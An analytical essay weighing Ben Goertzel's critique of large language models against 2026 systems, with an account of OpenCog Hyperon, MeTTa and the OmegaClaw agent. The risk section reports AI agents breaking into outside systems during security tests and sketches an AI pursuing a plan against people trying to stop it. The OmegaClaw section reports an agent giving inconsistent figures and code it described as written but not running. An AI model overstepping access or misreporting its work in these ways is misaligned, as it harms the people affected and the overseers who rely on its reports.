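Astra did better at the lowest setting with its earlier reasoning available than at the highest setting without it. With that reasoning, it also used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved both ways. Probably, Astra could work out the rules in either setup, but in the standard one its notes left things out and it had to work them out again. This supports Goertzel's emphasis on memory. It also shows that a fairly crude fix can help a lot, since the adapter did not change the model.

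### Memory and learning after deployment

Goertzel argued that LLMs have no lifelong episodic memory, which is a person's record of what happened to them, where, when and with whom. He credited LLMs with a sophisticated working memory for language, but thought that "gluing" a long-term store onto an LLM would not let it use the store in all the ways that long-term goals require.

After deployment, LLMs now learn mainly through the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. A model can pick up a new notation or the rules of a game there without any change to its weights. But the text disappears when the session ends, and a long session has to be condensed, which loses detail. A large window also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra had become worse at reasoning over long contexts.

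Developers let the model save notes and retrieve them in later sessions. This works well for facts, such as what a customer asked for last month. It can also work for some skills, because a saved program is a stored procedure, which partly answers Goertzel's claim that LLMs lack procedural memory. But the model has to select what to save before it is clear what will be useful, and later it has to find the right note. Astra's score in the standard setup gives some idea of how much poor notes can hurt performance.

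Practice improves people in ways that they couldn't put into notes, and the closest equivalent for an LLM is a change to its weights. Developers change the weights when they fine-tune a model or train a new version. They don't generally let a deployed model update its own weights after each day's work, because the updates could cause catastrophic forgetting and the company would have to retest the model after each one.

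An agent that has done a job for a year has the same underlying abilities as on its first day and a longer file of notes to read. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on whether Astra counts as AGI, makes the same complaint about Astra, which invents notation for one task and discards it instead of building on it in the next. In 2025, *A Definition of AGI* scored models on ten areas of human cognition and put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. Those figures are too old to show how Astra would score overall, but better note-taking since then has not enabled models to learn on the job as people do.

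How much this matters depends on the work. A transcript is probably enough for a task that takes a day, but not for a job in which most of the skill comes from years of working with the same people and machines. Goertzel's diagnosis has held up better here than it did on reasoning.

### Goals and self-knowledge

In 2023 most LLM products only replied to people. Exceptions such as AutoGPT took a goal from the user, then used GPT-4 to make a plan and carry out each step. Goertzel called such systems "extremely simplistic" and thought they lacked what matters about human goals, which grow out of a person's life and change with it. People who take on someone else's goal do so because it fits in with the rest of their lives, and this affects how they pursue it. He linked the lack of any such context to LLMs' failures as artists and innovators.

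LLM agents now routinely pursue users' goals. ARC-AGI-3 requires slightly more, since the player has to discover the goal that each game's designers set. Neither involves forming a goal of one's own, and it's not obvious that AGI requires it. Someone who never wanted anything but did whatever you asked brilliantly would be very strange, but they would still be intelligent.

Goertzel's argument is stronger on what he calls goal system management, which includes balancing several goals and resolving conflicts between them over a long period. Huxiu's essay describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco, where it fell behind on the rent, approved time off indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. This is only one anecdote, and many people also lose money on new shops. The essay also reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but at 80%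 the limit falls to about 70 minutes, which is much shorter than the time over which a shop has to be run.

Goertzel and his colleagues tried to use LLMs to recommend music. When they asked for listenable modern classical music with unusual time signatures, Llama suggested five pieces by Steve Reich. They asked again for music that was not by Reich, and two of the five suggestions were still his. When they asked for something halfway between Garth Brooks and Schoenberg, GPT-4 invented a song called "The Twelve-Tone Two-Step".

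So they changed the design to show the LLM a few examples of how to turn a request into tags for mood, movement and voice, then pass the tags to an ordinary music search engine. They developed this into an app that finds background music for advertisements. Goertzel argued that most of the general intelligence in the app came from the people who had worked out how to combine the pieces. He wrote that if an AI could assemble the same app from a one-sentence request, "we will be a step closer" to human-capable AGI, at least in app design.

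Coding agents now do much larger jobs than assembling a music-search app. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. Astra's game-playing programs show that an LLM can also choose its own tools for a problem. It is fair to treat the milestone as passed. The test has become easier in one respect, because Goertzel published the design and later models may have trained on it. It also leaves out the hardest part of the original work, which was noticing that the recommendations were bad, and that took people who had heard the songs. Passing the milestone doesn't contradict Goertzel's thesis, since he thought upgraded LLMs might manage it without a breakthrough to AGI.

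Goertzel also said that LLMs lacked "reflective sensing", the ability to think about their own history and internal states. When GPT-4 kept getting a factorisation wrong, it never concluded that it was bad at factoring numbers of that size.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a narrow form of this ability in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, which was not designed to have access to its internal states, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It almost never reported an injection when there was none. In the successful cases it reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so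 it can't have been inferring the answer from its own words. A 20% success rate is far too low to rely on, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs have no access at all to their internal states.

### Tests of AGI and the question of risk

The AGI Society published its assessment of Astra on 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the model. The society's *Leadership & Board* page lists Goertzel as chair of the board of directors, so he is not a neutral party. The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. For some tests, including Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some proposed dimensions of intelligence. It also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other systems, such as the stronger internal model that produced OpenAI's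 work on the Navier-Stokes problem.

Goertzel devised the robot student test, one of the proposals on the society's list. A robot passes if it enrols at a university, takes the same classes as the human students and earns a degree. Astra could probably pass many of the written exams already. The rest of the degree would be much harder, because the robot would have to handle laboratory equipment, build on what it had learned two years earlier and keep up with several courses at once. OpenAI has not published a benchmark score for Astra that covers all of these tasks.

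In 2023 Goertzel also thought it "dubious" to raise existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, in connection with the LLMs of the time, because they were so far from human-capable AGI. That was a defensible view of GPT-4. But in 2026, AI agents broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

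An AI system can cause serious harm without being AGI in Goertzel's sense. A system doesn't meet his definition if it falls short of people in even one dimension, and that dimension may have nothing to do with the harm. An agent can break into a hospital's network without a lifelong memory. It also doesn't need goals of its own if a person gives it a harmful goal or it pursues a harmless one recklessly.

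Saying that an AI could cause human extinction is a much larger claim than saying it could carry out a break-in. Goertzel could reply that causing extinction would require an AI to pursue a plan for months or years against people trying to stop it, and that this would take memory and goal management that LLM agents still lack. That argument is reasonable, but it would no longer hold if developers fixed those two weaknesses, even if the resulting system still fell short of AGI in other ways.

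## How OpenCog Hyperon is meant to work and what it has shown

Goertzel's alternative to an LLM-centred system is a collection of different AI programs that share one large memory. He has been working on versions of this since the late 1990s. The first, Webmind, was meant to spread self-organising software agents across the internet, but the technology of the time wasn't good enough. The next, the Novamente Cognition Engine, ran its AI programs on a central knowledge store called the Atomspace. It had limited uses in language and signal processing, and in 2008 the team released large parts of it as the open-source project OpenCog.

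By about 2020, OpenCog was too hard to scale up and use. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a deep-learning library, but OpenCog ran far more slowly than neural network software. Some of the developers therefore rebuilt it almost from scratch as Hyperon, with a new programming language called MeTTa. Goertzel had long regarded inventing a language as "a temptation that the serious AGI researcher should probably resist", because people who gave in could lose 30 years to language design. Goertzel and colleagues explain that he made an exception because the team had already built prototypes in other languages and knew what it needed.

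### Atomspace and MeTTa

The Atomspace is a metagraph. In an ordinary graph, such as a map of friendships, each link joins two nodes, but a link in a metagraph can join any number of nodes or other links. This makes it easy to store statements about statements. To record that Anna doubts that Plato was mortal, the system can link "Anna" to the link between "Plato" and "mortal". The developers call both nodes and links "Atoms".

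MeTTa programs consist of Atoms too, so one program can search and rewrite another, or itself. The 2023 Hyperon paper gives a three-line program that draws a conclusion about Plato. The first line stores a fact:

```
(Fact (Human Plato))
```

The second line stores a rule, with $x as a variable:

```
(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))
```

The third line searches the Atomspace for a rule and a fact that fit together, and ends with the form that the answer should take:

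```
! (match &self (, (Implies $a $b) (Fact $a)) (Inferred $b))
```

The search then goes as follows:

1. The pattern (Implies $a $b) matches the stored rule, so $a becomes (Human $x) and $b becomes (Mortal $x).
2. The pattern (Fact $a) is now (Fact (Human $x)), which matches the stored fact if $x is Plato.
3. MeTTa puts Plato in place of $x everywhere, so $b becomes (Mortal Plato), and the program outputs (Inferred (Mortal Plato)).

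"Implies" and "Fact" are only labels here, and the query acts as a rule of logic. Researchers can therefore write many kinds of logic in MeTTa, and a system could in principle revise its own rules of inference. Matching also works in both directions. For example, the Atomspace might hold the facts that Fritz croaks and eats flies, that anything that does both is a frog, and that frogs are green. MeTTa can then work out whether Fritz is green, and it can also search for something green and find Fritz.

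This flexibility makes MeTTa hard to read. Adam Vandervorst, one of the developers, showed that renaming a few symbols turns an arithmetic definition into a line that seems to be about making money.

### The programs that share the memory

Most knowledge has exceptions, unlike "all humans are mortal". Hyperon uses probabilistic logic networks (PLN) to reason with rules that hold only some of the time.

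Suppose that 80% of a hospital's nurses work nights, and that 90% of all staff who work nights drink coffee. Multiplying the two gives 72%, but this leaves out nurses who work days and drink coffee. To include them, PLN also uses the shares of all staff who work nights and who drink coffee, say 20% and 30%. Night workers who drink coffee make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the staff, so day workers who drink coffee make up the other 12%. Since 80% of the staff work days, 0.12 / 0.8 = 15% of day workers drink coffee. The estimate for nurses is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 75%.

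In general, if s_AB is the share of A that is also B, and s_B is the share of everything that is B, then

s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

The formula assumes that once someone's shift is known, being a nurse makes no further difference to whether they drink coffee. If that is wrong, the 75% may be wrong too, and a long chain of deductions can accumulate many such errors. So PLN has its own version of the multiplying errors that Goertzel criticizes in LLMs, although it at least records each step.

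Evolutionary program learning is for problems where it's easy to score an answer but hard to reason towards one. It starts with a population of small programs, keeps those that score best, and alters or combines them to make the next generation. OpenCog's version is called MOSES.

Both methods need a way to decide which Atoms to work on. An Atomspace with 300 million Atoms contains about 45 quadrillion pairs, so no program can try every combination. Economic attention allocation (ECAN) gives each Atom a short-term and a long-term importance value, and importance spreads along the links. Atoms whose short-term importance is above a threshold serve as the system's working memory.

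Goertzel expects these methods to achieve much more together than separately, which he calls "cognitive synergy". When one process gets stuck, it translates its partial results into a form that another can work on. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes three ways to extend a pattern that the system has found in its data. A pattern miner tries extensions by brute force, MOSES evolves them, and PLN looks for extensions that follow from the system's stored knowledge. Suppose MOSES is evolving a program that predicts a disease from genetic data, and the programs' scores stop improving. PLN might infer from stored biological knowledge that two of the genes affect the same process, and MOSES could then test programs that combine them.

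Different methods plausibly get stuck in different places, so one may be able to help another. But that help has to be worth more than the time spent asking for it and translating between methods, and a shared memory doesn't guarantee that. In *ActPC-Chem* (2024), Goertzel wrote that having all the components use probabilities was a good start but "doesn't go far enough", and he tentatively suggested that they also share a logic.

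### The language model's place and the argument about the hub

Hyperon can include LLMs. Developers can give an LLM the same interface as the Atomspace, making it a "neural Atomspace" that the other programs can query. For example, PLN could look up the capital of Mongolia by searching for a match to (Capital Mongolia $x). The interface would turn this into an English question, send it to the LLM and convert the answer into an Atom. Since the answer may be made up, the system should store it as uncertain evidence.

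Developers could also turn PLN's conclusions into sentences and train the LLM on them, so that it would learn things nobody had written down. It would also learn PLN's mistakes, which are much harder to remove from a network's weights than from the Atomspace.

Goertzel and his colleagues object to making the LLM the hub, the component that coordinates the others. They described the LLM agents of 2023 as "crude hubs" because the parts could communicate only through prompts. Potapov gave the example of an LLM that passes a chess game to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The LLM then has no representation of what is happening on the board, so it couldn't direct MuZero to deliver checkmate with a rook, or to play on two boards and always move the same type of piece on both. Potapov concluded that an AGI needs a shared representation of the world that all its parts can use, which the Atomspace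 is meant to provide. He thought a single huge network would need far more data and computing power than anyone had to learn such a representation, if it could learn one at all.

Goertzel also argued that the brain's networks for high-level control don't seem to work like transformers, so anything in the brain that does resemble one probably has a subordinate role. This is weak support, because he and his colleagues also stress that Hyperon doesn't copy the brain in detail.

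Potapov's example is much less convincing now. An LLM that writes code could keep track of both boards in a short program, so it wouldn't need to hold them in its own network. It could then get a scored list of possible moves for each board from a chess engine and choose the best pair that uses the same type of piece. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it wrote programs to navigate its games.

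AI-produced proofs follow the same pattern, with an LLM writing the proof and Lean checking it. They arguably vindicate Goertzel, since the most impressive results in AI have come from joining a neural network to a strict symbolic system. But they could also be taken to refute him, because the LLM directs the work and Lean only accepts or rejects the LLM's proof.

Both readings are partly right because Goertzel makes two separate claims. The proofs support his claim that neural networks benefit from being paired with symbolic systems, but they count against his claim that an LLM makes a poor hub, at least in mathematics and programming. He could reply that the real meeting point in these systems is the code, which is the kind of flexible, symbolic medium he was asking for. That's fair, but it weakens the case for Hyperon, because Python and Lean already provide such a medium and LLMs are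 very good at writing both.

The hub argument is more convincing for work that lasts for months. An agent that runs a project has to keep thousands of facts, plans and half-finished ideas consistent with one another, whereas a program that tracks two chessboards can be discarded after the game. An Atomspace might do this better than a folder of notes, but nobody appears to have published a direct comparison.

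Other researchers have proposed combining LLMs with different systems. Goertzel discusses a sketch by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his student Edward Hu, in which the LLM supplies many specific patterns and a second learner looks for the shortest description that covers them. Shorter descriptions should generalise better and lead to fewer fabrications. Goertzel notes that finding them at scale has mostly proved intractable, although nobody had tried with the resources that went into GPT-4.

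### What the team has built

In 2023, Hyperon consisted of an early version of MeTTa and a proof of concept for a distributed Atomspace. The proof of concept held 300 million Atoms on five servers, and its lead developer, Andre Luiz de Senna, called its response times "encouraging". Potapov said two big challenges were storing at least as much knowledge as LLMs take in and avoiding the brittleness of older symbolic systems, which often broke down when a situation didn't fit their hand-written rules.

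In 2025, Goertzel presented *OpenCog Hyperon: A Practical Path to Beneficial AGI and ASI* at the AGI-25 conference in Reykjavik. That November, the ASI Alliance, a group that includes his SingularityNET, released Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1 for outside developers to try. It also released a test version of a blockchain meant to connect AI programs with different owners. In 2023, the team expected its tools to move from alpha to production versions by 2025, so the project is behind schedule.

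A whitepaper followed, and MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) reported it at the start of December. PRIMUS is the current version of the cognitive design that Hyperon is supposed to run. According to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, it has one loop that pursues goals and another that runs in the background, tidying up knowledge and looking for patterns. Neural networks can stay outside the Atomspace, behind an interface, or run inside it and learn by predictive coding, a method in which each part of a network corrects its own prediction errors. The notes also mention pilot projects in games, robotics, bioinformatics and mathematics.

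The clearest progress is in speed. PeTTa, a newer version of MeTTa, translates programs into Prolog, a logic programming language from the 1970s. Patrick Hammer, PeTTa's original designer, reports in *MeTTa language transpiler* that it runs on average at least 500 times faster than the project's earlier interpreter, but he points out that the earlier interpreter lacked most of the usual optimisations. So the figure mainly shows that MeTTa used to be extremely slow and is now practical to use.

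PeTTa can already use MORK, a fast database for the Atomspace, but the most striking numbers for MORK are goals. *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, the project's own page, sets a target of more than a billion Atoms on one powerful workstation and refers to a "potential" speed-up of thousands to millions of times on some tasks.

Even those speed-ups would not solve the main problem of symbolic reasoning, which is that the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length. If there are ten plausible inferences at every step, a program that runs 500 times faster can search fewer than three steps further in the same time (10^2.7 ≈ 500), and one that runs a million times faster can search six steps further. To search much further than that, the system has to guess well which steps are worth trying. Goertzel calls this inference control and has always treated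 it as central. Judging by the proofs of 2026, LLMs do this well, which is another reason to doubt that the LLM should have a minor role.

### OmegaClaw and the missing tests

Goertzel's newest system, OmegaClaw (2026), started with an LLM in control, so it was originally roughly the kind of system that he argued in 2023 would not become AGI. It is an agent that runs an LLM in a loop, with MeTTa code around it and an Atomspace as its memory. Goertzel wrote in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that he and his colleagues are now moving control from the LLM to the Atomspace "step by step."

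The best-documented demonstration is a conversation that Goertzel described in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*. With help from several LLMs, mainly GPT-5.5-Pro, he wrote a mathematical paper on when honesty is the best policy for an intelligent agent, and gave it to an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick. Max objected that the main result assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty. It cited an earlier audit of seven of its beliefs about itself, five of which turned out to be inflated. Only a challenge from one of Goertzel's colleagues had exposed them. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about scheduled audits, which take place whether or not the agent suspects a problem.

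Max drew on its own history to make this good objection, but some of the details are inconsistent. The new theorem uses θ, the share of hidden faults that an audit exposes. Max estimated its own θ at 0.286, reasoning that the colleague had caught two of the seven beliefs. Earlier it had said he caught five. If five beliefs were inflated, θ was 1 if the colleague caught all of them and 0.4 if he caught two. Goertzel presented 0.286 as an example of an agent connecting theory with its own experience, and did not mention the discrepancy.

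He also says in his subtitle that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly". When he asked a few days later, Max replied that it had written code for the audits but the code wasn't running in its main loop.

Goertzel says that Max is far from human-level AGI. It runs on ordinary LLMs with what he calls a "thin but real" layer of symbolic memory and reasoning, and it still lacks advanced inference control, the ability to create new concepts, and a trained connection between the LLM's internal activity and the Atomspace. Those are most of the features that are supposed to make Hyperon different, so it's hard to tell how much the Atomspace contributed to the conversation. The obvious control would be to give the same LLM the same history in a text file.

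Goertzel plans to add one PRIMUS mechanism at a time to a group of OmegaClaw agents, test the result, and keep only what helps. The tests would include mazes, a robot garden, software maintenance, formal proofs and a simulated society. He would also test mechanisms separately and together, which is the right way to look for synergy. Suppose the basic agent scores 40, PLN alone raises this to 45, and attention allocation alone raises it to 47. If the gains added up, the two together would score 52. A score of 60 would be evidence of synergy, and a score of 48 would mean that they interfered with each other. Goertzel lists ten component ideas for PRIMUS, which allow 1,024 combinations, so the team could test only a fraction of them.

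He also considers that general intelligence might appear only when all the parts are in place, so that a system with 19 of its 20 mechanisms would show very little. That would make Hyperon almost impossible to test before it was finished. He answers with the testable claim that any worthwhile mechanism should improve at least some measurements as soon as it is added, even if the largest gains come later.

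But in 2026 he acknowledged that the team didn't yet have the tests. Hyperon also appears to have no published results on public benchmarks. Goertzel reasonably distrusts benchmarks because developers optimise for them, but a score on ARC-AGI-3 would at least let readers compare OmegaClaw with the LLM inside it. Nearly three decades of work on this family of designs have produced no public evidence that the full combination beats simpler systems at anything requiring general intelligence.

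Detailed criticism from outside the project also seems scarce, perhaps because there are so few results to criticise. One reader who commented on Goertzel's plan doubted that anyone could give OmegaClaw his papers, let it run, and get a better version. The reader expected people to spend years finding and correcting the AI's blunders.

### What Goertzel has said since 2023

Goertzel's overall verdict on LLMs has changed little. In January 2023 he described ChatGPT's progress towards human-level AGI as "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit". In October 2024 he called o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, "A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI", and the next day he published a programming example titled "GPT o1 Does Not Know What It's Doing".

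Goertzel now relies more on LLMs in his own work. He estimated that they had produced the 30-page honesty paper 20 to 50 times faster than he could have written it by hand, though he still had to correct it and didn't consider it one of his better works. His plan for 2026 is for LLM-based agents to read his research papers, write the code for PRIMUS and run the experiments, with people answering questions when the agents get stuck. This is consistent with his thesis, since a system built by LLMs need not have an LLM at its centre. But his route to AGI now depends on LLMs doing a large share of difficult, original engineering, which is far more than he expected of them in 2023.

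In November 2023, Goertzel gave odds of 60 to 40 for AGI by late 2028. In 2026 he wrote that there was "no guarantee" his new approach would reach human-level AGI, but that the project was poised for explosive growth in "traction and capability" over the next three to twelve months. He also described the plan as a picture of how "the last few steps before the Singularity" might go. The Singularity is the point when AI begins to improve itself faster than people can follow.
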